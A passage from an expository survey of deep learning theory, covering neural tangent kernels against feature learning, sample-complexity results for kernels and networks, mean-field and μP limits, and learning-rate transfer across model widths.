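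### Very wide networks and very small steps

Because the three models agree at infinite width, a network with a better exponent than its kernel must eventually lose that advantage as it widens. Vyas and colleagues looked for this decline but found nearly equal exponents at widths 16 and 1,024 (0.276 and 0.279), both above the infinite kernel's 0.213. The networks were therefore still far from the infinite-width limit at width 1,024.

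With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, the network's error first fell as width grew and then rose towards that of the infinite kernel, while the empirical kernel's error kept falling towards the same value. On the house numbers, a training set of only 1,000 images allowed widths up to 4,096, and the network got clearly worse. This is unusual, since practitioners generally expect a wider network to do at least as well. The decline depends on the NTK parametrization, which seems to suppress something useful as width increases.

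The learning rate mattered more than the other settings. Tripling it raised the network's exponent to 0.333, and dividing it by 10 lowered the exponent to 0.262. At a thousandth of the original rate, the exponent was 0.204, close to the kernels' values. The NTK theorems describe continuous-time training, which a network approaches as its steps shrink. Much of the network's advantage on this task may therefore come from taking large steps.

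On an artificial task, the network outperformed both kernels even with very small steps. The label was the product of the signs of two out of 30 noisy inputs, and Vyas and colleagues could lower the learning rate until the results stopped changing. The network did better still at higher rates. The same test was not feasible on photographs, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain on a natural task with infinitesimal steps.

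### What happens to the kernel during training

Training changes a network's empirical NTK. To test whether this change accounts for the network's better performance, researchers compute the after-kernel, which is the empirical NTK at the trained parameters, and use it to fit a new kernel regression. They leave out the trained network's predictions, so the regression can benefit from training only through the kernel.

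Vyas and colleagues trained the network on n examples, then fitted kernel regression to the same n examples using the after-kernel, which is the network's kernel at the end of training. The regression was about as accurate as the network, so kernel regression can match a trained network when it uses the kernel that training produced. The fixed-kernel theory fails because it doesn't explain how training produces that kernel.

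The after-kernel also improved when the network was trained on more data. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 500 and 1,024,000 images in a two-class problem, took the after-kernel of each, and fitted it to only 500 images. Accuracy rose over the whole range, so the networks' features were still improving at about a million images. When they fitted the after-kernels from 16,000 and 64,000 images to growing datasets, the exponents were only 0.103 and 0.097. The kernel from 64,000 images was more accurate, but neither improved with further data as fast as a network that could keep changing its features.

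Studies differ on when the kernel changes. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found, according to Vyas and colleagues, that the kernel changes rapidly in the first few passes through the data and much more slowly afterwards. Vyas and colleagues saved the kernel at many points during training on 64,000 images and fitted each version to the full training set. For about the first 140 batches, or half a pass through the data, the kernel hardly improved, and the network behaved like its linearized version. The kernel's test error then fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes until the training error dropped below 5%, after 32 passes.

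The two findings are compatible. If error falls by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in training length, it falls by that fraction between batches 100 and 1,000 and again between batches 1,000 and 10,000. The second stretch is ten times as long on an ordinary time axis, so the improvement seems to have almost stopped. The logarithmic plot is more useful for judging the kernel theory because it shows that later changes to the kernel still reduce the error substantially. A theory that treats the kernel as constant after a few passes would miss these changes.

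### Three promised benefits

If practical networks were close to the kernel regime, engineers could use several tools from kernel methods. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether these tools work for optimization, uncertainty estimates and learning a series of tasks.

For optimization, they examined natural gradient descent, which uses information about curvature and can be much faster than ordinary gradient descent on nearly linear models. Earlier work had proved fast convergence under two conditions. One is that the empirical NTK at initialization has only positive eigenvalues on the training set. The other limits how much the gradients may change near the starting point:

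‖J(θ) − J(θ₀)‖ ≤ (C/3)√λ_min, with C at most ½

Here J is the table of output gradients for all the training examples, and λ_min is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. The inequality must hold everywhere within a distance of 3‖y − f₀(X)‖/√λ_min from the initial parameters. A small λ_min makes the inequality harder to satisfy because it both enlarges this region and tightens the limit inside it.

Networks met the eigenvalue condition at modest widths, around 500 units on the artificial tasks, but none met the other condition. Wenger and colleagues tried a network with one hidden layer and up to 10 million units on just 16 data points. The theory gives an explicit guarantee for this case at sufficient width, but the network still failed the condition. For a wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measured value of C was many orders of magnitude too large, and more data made it worse.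 The theorem's conditions are sufficient for fast convergence, so natural gradient descent could still be fast on these networks, but the theorem can't be used to justify that claim.

The test of uncertainty used bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. A common rule picks the action with the highest value of

predicted reward + γ × uncertainty

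where γ controls how much the algorithm explores. Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.2 with 0.1. With γ = 0.1 the rule picks the better action. With γ = 100 the scores are 5.9 and 10.2, and it picks the worse one merely because less is known about it. NTK theory supplies a value of γ with a performance guarantee, but for networks of realistic width this value quickly became enormous. On standard benchmarks, the resulting algorithm often did no better than choosing at random, and increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference.

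The algorithms that performed well in this test also computed their uncertainties from the empirical NTK, but they used a small constant γ or set the scale of the uncertainty from the data by a standard Bayesian method. So the empirical kernel gave useful uncertainty estimates here, and the constant derived from the infinite-width theory caused the failure.

Networks that learn several tasks in a row tend to forget the earlier ones. Earlier work reported that wider networks forget less and suggested the kernel regime as the reason, since parameters that barely move can overwrite little. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this for a shallow network on rotated MNIST digits. Wide residual networks trained on photographs also forgot less as width increased, but only after short training. This was mostly because the wider networks had learned each task less well and so had less to forget. When the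 researchers trained them to high accuracy on every task, forgetting did not decrease with width, and the parameters still moved far from their starting values.

These experiments used the widths and datasets of ordinary image classifiers, and Wenger and colleagues do not claim that much wider networks would behave the same way. They also did not test other parametrizations, under which features can change at any width.

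### Where kernels do well

In the same studies, kernels sometimes did better than networks, mostly when data were scarce. In classifying dogs and horses, the infinite NTK was more accurate than the network at the smallest training sizes, but the network improved faster with more data and overtook it. In classifying house numbers as odd or even, the network was ahead from the smallest size. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the kernel's inductive bias suits that task poorly.

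In 2021, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues identified tasks on which linearized networks match or beat the original networks. According to Vyas and colleagues, Ortiz-Jiménez's group also found that networks scale better with data than the empirical NTK at initialization. Kernels have also become practical on larger datasets. Computing a pooled convolutional kernel for CIFAR-10 typically took Lee and colleagues about 1,200 GPU hours, but by 2023 Adlam and colleagues had run kernel regression on millions of examples.

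*Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) most directly challenges the usual explanation of the gap. Sernau argues that an infinite layer of random hidden units already contains every feature that training could have produced, so the output weights only have to select the useful ones. He proves that any change to the distribution of hidden units is equivalent to a change in the output weights, provided the original distribution covers all possible units smoothly. On this view, freezing the hidden layers does not limit what an infinite network can represent, and kernels do worse partly because they correspond to training with plain stochastic gradient descent, while the best networks use adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

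In an experiment he calls "cursory," Sernau tested this on a six-layer transformer trained on web text for 40,000 steps. He replaced only the blocks of ordinary hidden units between the attention layers. A standard kernel version did worse than a block of the same width whose hidden weights were frozen. Neither could learn features in that block, so a lack of feature learning cannot explain the difference. A kernel version that imitates a modified Adam closely matched the frozen block at every width he tried.

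This is good evidence that the choice of optimizer can make a kernel look worse than it is. But the new kernel matched the frozen block, not the fully trained one, so the result doesn't show that feature learning is unimportant. Sernau expects the two to converge at infinite width but left that experiment to later work. The choice of optimizer can't explain the exponents that Vyas and colleagues measured, because they trained the network and both kernels with the same optimizer.

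The proof also does not cover how much data is required. An infinite frozen layer may contain the right feature, but regression spreads its weight over all the features that fit the training examples, and it may need many examples to single out the right one. Kumar and colleagues studied grokking with a quadratic target of this kind. The initial kernel could represent the target, but needed far more examples to learn it than a network that learned the relevant direction.

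## Why a fixed kernel needs more data on harder tasks

A fixed kernel defines how similar any two inputs are before any labels are used. A task is hard for a kernel when the target depends on a few directions or combinations of the inputs that this similarity measure does not already emphasize. For example, the function x₁³ − 3x₁ uses a single coordinate, but with a kernel that treats 1,000 coordinates alike, learning it takes enough examples to distinguish it from the other cubic functions of 1,000 variables. Several theorems compare this number of examples with the number needed by a network that learns features.

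### Counting the patterns a kernel treats alike

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied rotation-invariant kernels on inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The value of such a kernel stays the same if both inputs rotate together. The infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights has this property at any depth.

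They proved that if the number of examples lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either, no such kernel can do better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel regression with a small constant added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix does about as well as that polynomial. Learning structure of degree k therefore takes on the order of d^k examples. With fewer than about d³ examples, a kernel predicts x₁³ − 3x₁ no better than always guessing zero.

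The factor d^k comes from the kernel's eigenvalues. A rotation-invariant kernel treats all directions alike, so all patterns of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. There are about d^k/k! independent patterns of degree k. The eigenvalues of all patterns add up to the similarity of an input with itself, which is a fixed number, so the eigenvalue of each degree-k pattern is at most about k!/d^k of that total. Kernel regression learns a pattern only when there are enough examples to make up for its small eigenvalue.

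For d = 1,000 and k = 4, d^k is 10¹². This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theorem lets d go to infinity and leaves out constant factors. For example, a sphere in 1,000 dimensions has about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ independent patterns of degree four, which is smaller than d^k by a factor of about 4! = 24.

A fixed kernel can need much more data than gradient descent on a neuron to learn the same target. Suppose the target is a single neuron, φ(w·x), where x has d dimensions, w is unknown and φ is not a polynomial. Ghorbani and colleagues show that if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d, the kernel's error stays above some positive level. They cite a proof that, for suitable φ, gradient descent on one neuron of the same form needs only on the order of d log d examples, or about 7,000 for d = 1,000. This comparison favors the neuron because it already has the same form as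 the target.

### Finding the direction first

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved a similar result for a network that does not have the target's form built in. Their target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions in a d-dimensional Gaussian input. A network with one hidden layer learns it from on the order of

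d²r + dr^p

examples. With one relevant direction, d = 1,000 and p = 4, this is 10⁶ + 10³, or about a million, compared with 10¹² for the kernel.

Their training procedure differs from ordinary training. It first subtracts the average and the best linear fit from the labels, then takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay set to cancel their initial values. Finally, it redraws the biases and trains only the output weights.

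The single step on the hidden weights finds the relevant direction. The network's initial output is zero, so the first gradient depends only on how the labels correlate with each unit's response. For a unit with weights w, this gradient is roughly proportional to Hw, where H is the matrix of the target's second derivatives with respect to the inputs, averaged over the inputs. If the target depends on a single direction u, then H = c·uuᵀ for some constant c, and

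Hw = c(u·w)u

The result points along u or −u regardless of w, so after the step every hidden unit responds almost entirely to u·x. Training the output weights is then a one-dimensional regression, which needs little data to fit a degree-four polynomial.

The d² term comes from the number of examples needed to distinguish this gradient from sampling noise. A random w of length 1 overlaps with u by about 1/√d, so the signal is about that size. An average over n examples has a random error of about √(d/n) across its d coordinates. The signal and the error are equal when n = d². For example, with d = 1,000 and a million examples, both are about 0.03.

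The comparison of 10⁶ with 10¹² leaves out constants, logarithms and a condition number κ, which for one direction is the inverse of the constant c. The full bound multiplies the first term by κ² and the second by κ^(2p). In the researchers' test function, κ is 1. If the quadratic part were ten times weaker, the second term would grow from 10³ to 10¹¹, and the bound would be only about ten times smaller than the kernel's 10¹². The theorem gives an upper bound, so the network might need less data. Damian and colleagues also cite an algorithm that needs data only in proportion to d, though it is not a form of gradient descent.

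If the target has no quadratic part in some relevant direction, H misses that direction. Damian and colleagues argue heuristically that, for certain targets that depend on one direction and have no quadratic part, any gradient-based learner needs at least on the order of d^(p/2) examples. For p = 6 and d = 1,000 that is 10⁹, far fewer than the kernel's 10¹⁸.

They tested the prediction in ten dimensions, with a target whose variance came equally from a quadratic and a quartic component. Even with 100 hidden units, their procedure reduced the excess error almost to zero. The linearized network and a network with frozen random hidden units learned only the quadratic component.

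### How large the first step must be

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, examined the first gradient step more closely, letting the width, input dimension and number of examples grow in proportion. With so few examples, the NTK and many other kernels cannot do better than the best linear function of the inputs.

They proved that the first step changes the hidden weights by an approximately rank-one matrix, so all units move along nearly the same line, each by an amount proportional to its output weight. This line points roughly along the label-weighted average of the inputs, which estimates the linear part of the target. If the target depends on one direction and has a linear part, the hidden units begin to align with that direction. Damian and colleagues removed the linear part in advance, so their step followed the quadratic part.

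The benefit depends on the learning rate. If the rate stays constant as the width grows, each unit's weights change by a shrinking fraction of their length. Regression on the new features then does better than regression on the random ones, but still cannot beat the best linear function. If the rate grows with the square root of the width, the change is comparable in size to the initial weights, and regression on the new features beats the best linear function for some targets. The maximal update parametrization scales the learning rate in the same way.

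Although Ba and colleagues used Gaussian inputs and a smooth φ, and fitted the output weights to fresh data, their result could plausibly explain why Vyas and colleagues' network scaled much like its kernels at a very small learning rate.

### Learning a staircase one step at a time

Some targets have no direction that a single step could find, but become easy to learn in stages. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three coordinates hidden among d inputs, each +1 or −1:

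h₁ = z₁z₂z₃

h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Regression on any fixed set of features needs at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either h₁ or h₂, because the relevant coordinates could be any three of the d. For d = 1,000, that is on the order of 10⁹ examples. A network with one hidden layer can learn h₂ from a number of examples proportional to d, but it needs more for h₁.

The difference comes from which correlations gradient descent can use at each stage. Suppose a hidden unit starts with weights near zero. The average of h₂ times z₁ is 1, so gradient descent increases the unit's weight on z₁. The average of h₂ times z₂ is zero, so the weight on z₂ gets no such increase at first. Once the unit responds to z₁, its slope depends on z₁, and the gradient for z₂ then includes the average of h₂ times z₁z₂, which is 1. The weight on z₃ then grows in the same way. For h₁, only the product of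 all three coordinates correlates with the target, so no single weight gets the initial increase that z₁ gets under h₂.

The merged-staircase property generalizes this example. A target has the property if its products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new coordinate. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ qualifies, because its last product introduces no new coordinate. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ introduces two. Abbe and colleagues prove that the property is necessary for learning with on the order of d examples, and sufficient except for rare choices of coefficients. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proves that, for a class of targets, networks learn the products in sequence. It calls this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because training slows near a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat, before moving to the next.

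A fixed kernel also learns low-degree patterns before high-degree ones. But while each product the network learns makes the next one easier to find, learning z₁ doesn't reduce the data the kernel needs to learn z₁z₂. Each additional degree multiplies the data the kernel needs by about d.

The theorem covers a network whose output is multiplied by 1/width and that sees each example once. Damian and colleagues point out that the condition depends on the hidden weights effectively starting at zero. The product of two coordinates lacks the property, but they cite proofs that a network with one hidden layer can learn a noisy version of this product from on the order of d examples. A target without the property may therefore still be easy for a network trained in another way.

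### When feature learning improves the scaling exponent

These results compare the data needed to learn one particular structure, but real tasks mix many patterns, and their error usually falls gradually. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) analyzes a solvable model of this situation, in which a network with two trainable layers linearly combines many features whose eigenvalues follow a power law. If only the output layer learns, this is kernel regression, and the loss falls with training time t as t^(−β). A small β means much of the target lies in patterns with small eigenvalues.

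They call a task hard if β is below 1. In that case, an exact fit would require infinitely large weights on the kernel's features. When both layers learn, the exponent on hard tasks rises from β to

2β/(1 + β)

For β = 0.2, the new exponent is 1/3, so halving the loss takes 8 times as much training instead of 32. As β approaches zero, feature learning nearly doubles the exponent. On easy tasks, with β above 1, the exponent doesn't change, although training may still be faster by a constant factor.

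A rough argument gives the same formula. In a linear network with two layers, each layer's weights multiply the gradient of the other, so learning speeds up as the weights grow. Let τ be the training time that a fixed kernel would need to reach the same point. On a hard task, the squared size of the fitted weights grows like τ^(1−β), and the speed of learning is proportional to their size:

dτ/dt ∝ τ^((1−β)/2)

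The solution is τ ∝ t^(2/(1+β)), and substituting it into τ^(−β) gives t^(−2β/(1+β)), which contains the new exponent. On an easy task the weights approach a finite size, so the speed levels off.

The researchers found support for the model in nonlinear networks that fitted functions on a circle and in convolutional networks trained on images. Vyas and colleagues found that the trained network's exponent was about 1.4 times that of its infinite NTK. This ratio is within the model's range, but they measured how classification error changes with dataset size, whereas the formula describes how loss changes with training time.

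### Why a fixed kernel carries little from one task to another

Developers often train a network on a task with plenty of data and then fine-tune it, or continue training it, on a related task with less. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that a fixed kernel can barely benefit from this. Training on the first task doesn't change the kernel, so it only changes the function that training on the second task starts from.

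When a network trained on one task is then trained on a second with a constant kernel, the function it learned on the first task replaces the random initial function in the solution. The network keeps this function and adds a kernel regression on the difference between it and the new target. Suppose both targets have an average square of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the network has learned the first one perfectly. The difference has an average square of 2 − 2ρ, compared with 1 for a network that starts at zero, so the first task reduces what is left to learn only if ρ is above ½. The average square of the difference is 2 if the targets are uncorrelated and 4 if the second target is the negative of the first.

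The essay illustrates the same point with two tasks that both involve eyes. For one to help with the other, the eyes must relate to the output in the same way in both, because reversing the sign of the new target can make a helpful starting point harmful. By contrast, a network that had learned to detect eyes would only need to reverse some output weights.

In the comments on the essay, johnswentworth objected that the argument covered only one gradient step, while fitting the data takes many. The author replied that the original NTK paper proves the result for any number of steps. Johnswentworth accepted this, but argued that the starting point still matters when many functions fit the new data, because it influences which one training finds. In response, the author weakened the claim from "no transfer" to the minimum possible transfer, which is roughly what the calculation above describes.

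The commenter also thought the kernel theory predicted networks' performance on their original tasks so well that it probably captured whatever makes transfer work. The author answered that those tasks were easy, and cited the gaps between ordinary and linearized networks on photographs. The commenter said this moved him moderately toward the author's view. He had also found a study in which transfer with a tangent kernel seemed to succeed. The author read it and found that the researchers had first trained the network in the ordinary way and then used the trained network's kernel, so the features had already changed.

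Another commenter suggested that a large random network might already contain a car detector, since researchers had found that random networks contain subnetworks that perform as well as trained networks. The author replied that the number of possible subnetworks grows exponentially with the number of units, so a search through them can find a rare detector. The kernel averages over units, so a detector in a tiny fraction of them has almost no effect on it.

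Nobody in the exchange tested transfer directly, but work by Damian and colleagues is relevant. They prove that after their network has learned the relevant directions from about d²r examples, it needs only on the order of r^p more to learn a second polynomial of those directions, regardless of d. In their test, the first target was part quadratic and part cubic in one direction, and the second was purely cubic. After d² examples of the first task, the network began learning the second from just a few examples. With little pretraining, the second task took about d³ examples. According to the theory of Ghorbani and colleagues, a fixed kernel with d² examples would have learned at most the quadratic part of the first target, and that part is uncorrelated with the second target.

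### Where the data or the kernel already helps

The theorems assume that inputs vary equally in every direction or consist of independent random bits, so the inputs alone don't show which features matter. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and 3,072² is about 9.4 million, so if the images were spread evenly over a sphere, a fully connected kernel trained on 50,000 of them could learn only linear functions. But natural images vary mostly along relatively few directions, and Karkada and colleagues showed that kernels can learn quadratic patterns along these directions before linear patterns along weaker ones.

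The dimension that matters for a kernel can therefore be much smaller than the number of input variables. If 30 directions carried nearly all the variation and the target depended on them, d⁴ would be 810,000 instead of about 9 × 10¹³. The kernel would still have difficulty with a target that depends on faint details, because directions with little variance have small eigenvalues.

A kernel can also have the right structure built in. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, finds that infinitely wide convolutional networks can escape the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the data needed as inputs get larger, if the target is local. A local target depends on small neighborhoods of the input, such as patches of an image. Roughly speaking, a patch of nine pixels has about 9⁴, or 6,561, fourth-degree patterns to distinguish, while a whole image has trillions. This advantage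 comes from the designer's knowledge that neighboring pixels belong together, so it does not help if the relevant pixels are scattered in a way that nobody knows in advance.

### Kernels that adapt to the labels

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin showed in 2024 that a kernel method can also learn features. Their recursive feature machine measures the distance between two inputs with an adjustable matrix M:

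distance² = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)

The method starts with ordinary distance and fits a kernel regression. It then computes the gradient of the fitted function at each training example, takes the outer product of each gradient with itself, and averages the results. This average becomes the new matrix M that defines distance in the next round, and the process repeats. If the fitted function changes only with x₁, distance under the new M depends only on x₁, so two inputs that differ only in x₂ count as identical. The next regression then has to fit a function of one variable instead of d.

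The researchers reported state-of-the-art results on tabular data. They also proposed that the weights in each layer of a trained network come to reflect the same average of gradients, a relationship called the neural feature ansatz. Simon and colleagues list the ansatz, along with scaling laws, among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

The method should be able to learn the test function of Damian and colleagues in the same way their network does. With somewhat more than d² examples, the first regression recovers the quadratic part. Its gradients point along u, so M emphasizes u and a later regression can fit the quartic part with less data. If the target had no low-degree part, the first regression would capture almost none of it, and its gradients might be too noisy to help.

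With a fixed kernel, therefore, the labels cannot change which inputs count as similar. Training the hidden weights by gradient descent lets them do so, as does updating the matrix M without any network. But a single matrix can stretch or shrink directions in the raw input and cannot by itself represent an object that may appear anywhere in a picture. A network with several layers can learn to recognize such an object from simpler parts.

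## Infinite-width limits that learn features, and settings that carry over from small models

A very wide network keeps its features fixed only under certain rules for scaling its output and learning rates. Under other rules, even an infinitely wide network learns features. Developers use such rules to tune a learning rate on a small model and apply it to a much larger one.

### The mean-field limit

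Take a network with one hidden layer and an output factor of 1/n:

f(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x)

Each unit then has to move by an amount of order 1 at any width, but the derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is only about 1/n, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n. Simon and colleagues credit several groups with working out the infinite-width limit around 2018. It is called the mean-field limit, a name taken from physics, and its equations describe how the distribution of the weights changes during training. The output starts at zero in this limit because the random output weights average to zero.

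A linear example shows how the kernel changes. Let φ(h) = h, and train on a single input x = 1 with target 1, starting from independent weights of variance 1. The output is the average of aw over the units, which starts at 0. The kernel, including the factor n from the learning rate, is the average of a² + w², which starts at 2. With η = 0.25, the first step adds 0.25w to each a and 0.25a to each w. This raises the output to 0.5 and the kernel to 2.125. The second step raises the output to 0.773, compared with 0.75 if the kernel had stayed constant. If the steps are very small, the kernel reaches about 2.83 by the time the output reaches 1. These numbers hold at infinite width. With an output factor of 1/√n and the matching learning rate, the kernel would have stayed at 2.

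### Features or a kernel, but never both

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out which limits are possible in deep networks. They considered every parametrization in which the learning rate, the spread of each layer's initial weights and a fixed multiplier on those weights scale as powers of the width. The standard, NTK and mean-field parametrizations belong to this family.

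Some members of the family are unusable. If the learning rate is too large for the width, hidden values or outputs grow without limit as the network widens, and if it is too small, the output never changes. Yang and Hu proved that in every other case, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a constant kernel, but not both.

Whether the infinite-width limit learns features depends on a single exponent, r. In a network of width n, training changes each value in the last hidden layer by about n^(−r), and the limit learns features only if r = 0. The NTK parametrization has r = ½, so with 10,000 units the values change by about 0.01. With r = ¼, they would change by about 0.1 at that width, but the changes would still vanish as the width grows, and the limit would again be a kernel.

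This means that some theories that improve on the NTK cannot be the infinite-width limit of any parametrization in this family. These theories add higher-order terms that let the kernel change slightly, and they may still describe finite networks. The Bayesian interpretation of the NNGP also doesn't apply to the feature-learning limits, because in those limits the network computes the same function for every random seed.

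Yang and Hu also prove that if the last layer is replaced for a new task, pretraining in the kernel limit is no better than random initialization, even when fine-tuning updates every layer. This strengthens the argument that a fixed kernel gains little from earlier training.

Yang and Hu's proof of the dichotomy covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smooth version of the ReLU, trained by SGD. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because a linear network with only its first layer trained changes its features and still follows a constant kernel. The theorem also assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. It therefore doesn't conflict with a simplified model Yang and Hu mention, in which a large learning rate pushes a network out of the kernel regime after a time that grows with the logarithm of the width.

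### How μP scales each layer

The standard parametrization uses one learning rate for all layers and gives the hidden and output weights a variance of 1/n, where n is the width. In a linear network with two hidden layers of 10,000 units, suppose one gradient step updates only the weights between those layers. No learning rate then changes both the output and each unit in the second hidden layer by about 1. A learning rate of 0.0001 changes the output by about 1 but each unit by only about 0.01. A learning rate of 0.01 changes each unit by about 1 but the output by about 100, because the units' changes line up with the output weights and their effects on the output add together.

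The maximal update parametrization (μP) divides the initial output weights by √n, which is 100 here. With a learning rate of 1, the hidden units and the output then both change by about 1. With only this change to the weights, the input layer's gradients would be too small to move its units noticeably, so μP also multiplies that layer's learning rate by n.

The table compares the scalings for plain SGD. To make them comparable, it includes any fixed multiplier in the weights when giving their variance and learning rate.

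| Layer | Initial variance, NTK | Learning rate, NTK | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | n |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1 |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n² | 1/n |

For one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field parametrization. In deeper networks, every layer learns features under μP, and Yang and Hu prove that no other stable parametrization in their family updates all the layers as strongly. When they trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of width n on CIFAR-10, the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n under the standard parametrization and stayed constant under μP.

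Most language models use Adam or a similar optimizer, which needs different learning rates. Adam rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In a network of width n, a hidden unit adds up n inputs. If the weight changes line up with those inputs, the unit's sum changes by about n times the learning rate, so the learning rate for hidden layers has to shrink like 1/n. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives this rule and credits Yang and Littwin with extending the theory to Adam in 2023. By the same reasoning, the output layer's rate also shrinks like 1/n, while the input layer's rate stays constant because its number of inputs doesn't depend on the width.

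### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu derive these limits with a technique they call Tensor Programs. They write all of training as a sequence of matrix multiplications, functions applied to each coordinate, and averages. At large width, the coordinates of every hidden vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, and the distribution at each step follows from the earlier ones. To check the method, they computed the limit for small networks with linear or quadratic units, and the loss curves of real networks of width 1,024 or 4,096 agreed with it.

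For nonlinear networks, the calculation soon becomes impractical. Even if φ is a polynomial, the calculation requires averaging another polynomial whose degree roughly doubles, at least, with each training step and is around 1,000 after ten steps. For realistic tasks, Yang and Hu therefore used linear networks with one hidden layer, whose limit reduces to a few numbers, as in the example above.

One of these tasks was Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word so that similar words have similar vectors. The vectors are tested on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". The infinite-width μP network did better than both the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks' results approached its results as their width grew. In a plot of the vectors for US cities and states, the μP network's vectors separated clearly into the two groups, while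 the NTK's were essentially random.

On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, a model has to learn a new classification task from a handful of labeled examples. Yang and Hu trained networks so that a few gradient steps would adapt them to each new task. The μP limit again outperformed the NTK and the finite networks.

Omniglot is the fairer comparison. The Word2Vec test uses the hidden features directly, and in the kernel limit those are the random initial ones, so the NTK could not have done well. The Omniglot procedure keeps the last layer, which lets a kernel model benefit from earlier training, but the NTK still did far worse. Both tests used linear networks, so they show that the μP limit can learn useful features, but not how well it would describe a deep nonlinear network.

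### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Suppose a developer wants to train a transformer of width 4,096 with Adam. Under μP, hyperparameter transfer works as follows:

1. The developer builds a transformer of width 256 with the same depth and trains it at ten different learning rates.
2. The lowest loss comes at a learning rate of, say, 0.004.
3. The large model is 16 times wider, so it keeps 0.004 for its input layer and uses a sixteenth of that, 0.00025, for its hidden and output layers.
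4. The developer trains the large model once.

The large model's hidden layers have 256 times as many parameters as the small model's. If every run trains on the same amount of text, the ten small runs together take roughly 4% of the computation of the large run.

In 2022, Yang and colleagues tested this on transformers of several widths, trained on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. According to Simon and colleagues, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard parametrization but stayed nearly constant under μP. The Adam calculation predicts this drop under the standard parametrization, since a learning rate that suits a narrow network changes the hidden units of a wide one too much.

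Later experiments largely confirmed the result but found that it depends on details of the model and its training. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Lingle's extensive tests showed that transfer works but is sensitive to some details of the architecture. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that transfer also depends on warmup, the practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the benefit appears mainly early in training and that longer runs need adjustments to weight decay.

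### Does μP work for the reason it gives?

The 1/n rule for Adam assumes that a hidden layer's weight changes line up fully with its inputs. If they were unrelated, the n contributions would mostly cancel and their sum would grow only like √n, so the learning rate would need to shrink like 1/√n. For a network 16 times wider, that means dividing the rate by 4 instead of 16.

Everett and colleagues questioned the assumption in 2024 after a large comparison of parametrizations, and found an alternative that performed at least as well as μP. Kosson and colleagues argued in 2026 that the assumption fails during training, and that weight decay makes the true alignment predictable. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer* reports that μP still transfers learning rates well where its assumptions fail, and examines why.

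Successful transfer is weaker evidence for the infinite-width theory than it first appears, because rules based on different assumptions can give similar learning rates over the widths that researchers test. A small error in the rule may also go unnoticed if the loss changes little near the best learning rate.

The normalized transformer, or nGPT, keeps its hidden states and the rows or columns of its weight matrices at length 1, which removes the need for weight decay and warmup. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, found that its best learning rate still changed with width and with the amount of training data, even though some of its settings already scaled with size. They measured partial alignment between weights and hidden states, so they chose an exponent halfway between those for no alignment and full alignment. The hidden learning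 rate then scales with width n as n^(−3/4), so a network 16 times wider uses a rate 8 times smaller.

Their version, νGPT, showed nearly perfect transfer across widths in 12-layer models trained on about 21 billion tokens. It transferred somewhat better than μP and matched the performance of a well-tuned nGPT. Because the exponent came partly from measurements, these results support the general method of scaling each layer separately more than they support the original theory.

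Shigida and colleagues also found that the best learning rate was proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power −1/3, which agrees with earlier measurements on ordinary transformers. Suppose a developer doubles both width and depth and keeps 20 tokens per parameter, so the training data grow about eightfold. With the same batch size, the token rule halves all the learning rates, and the width rule multiplies the hidden rate by a further 0.59, so the hidden rate ends up at about 30% of its original value. Under μP's width rule alone, it would be 50%. When width, depth and data were scaled together in this way, the best base learning rate stayed nearly the same for νGPT but not for nGPT, in results averaged over three seeds.

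### Two ways to make a network infinitely deep

Transformers are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running state instead of replacing it:

h_{l+1} = h_l + L^(−α)F_l(h_l)

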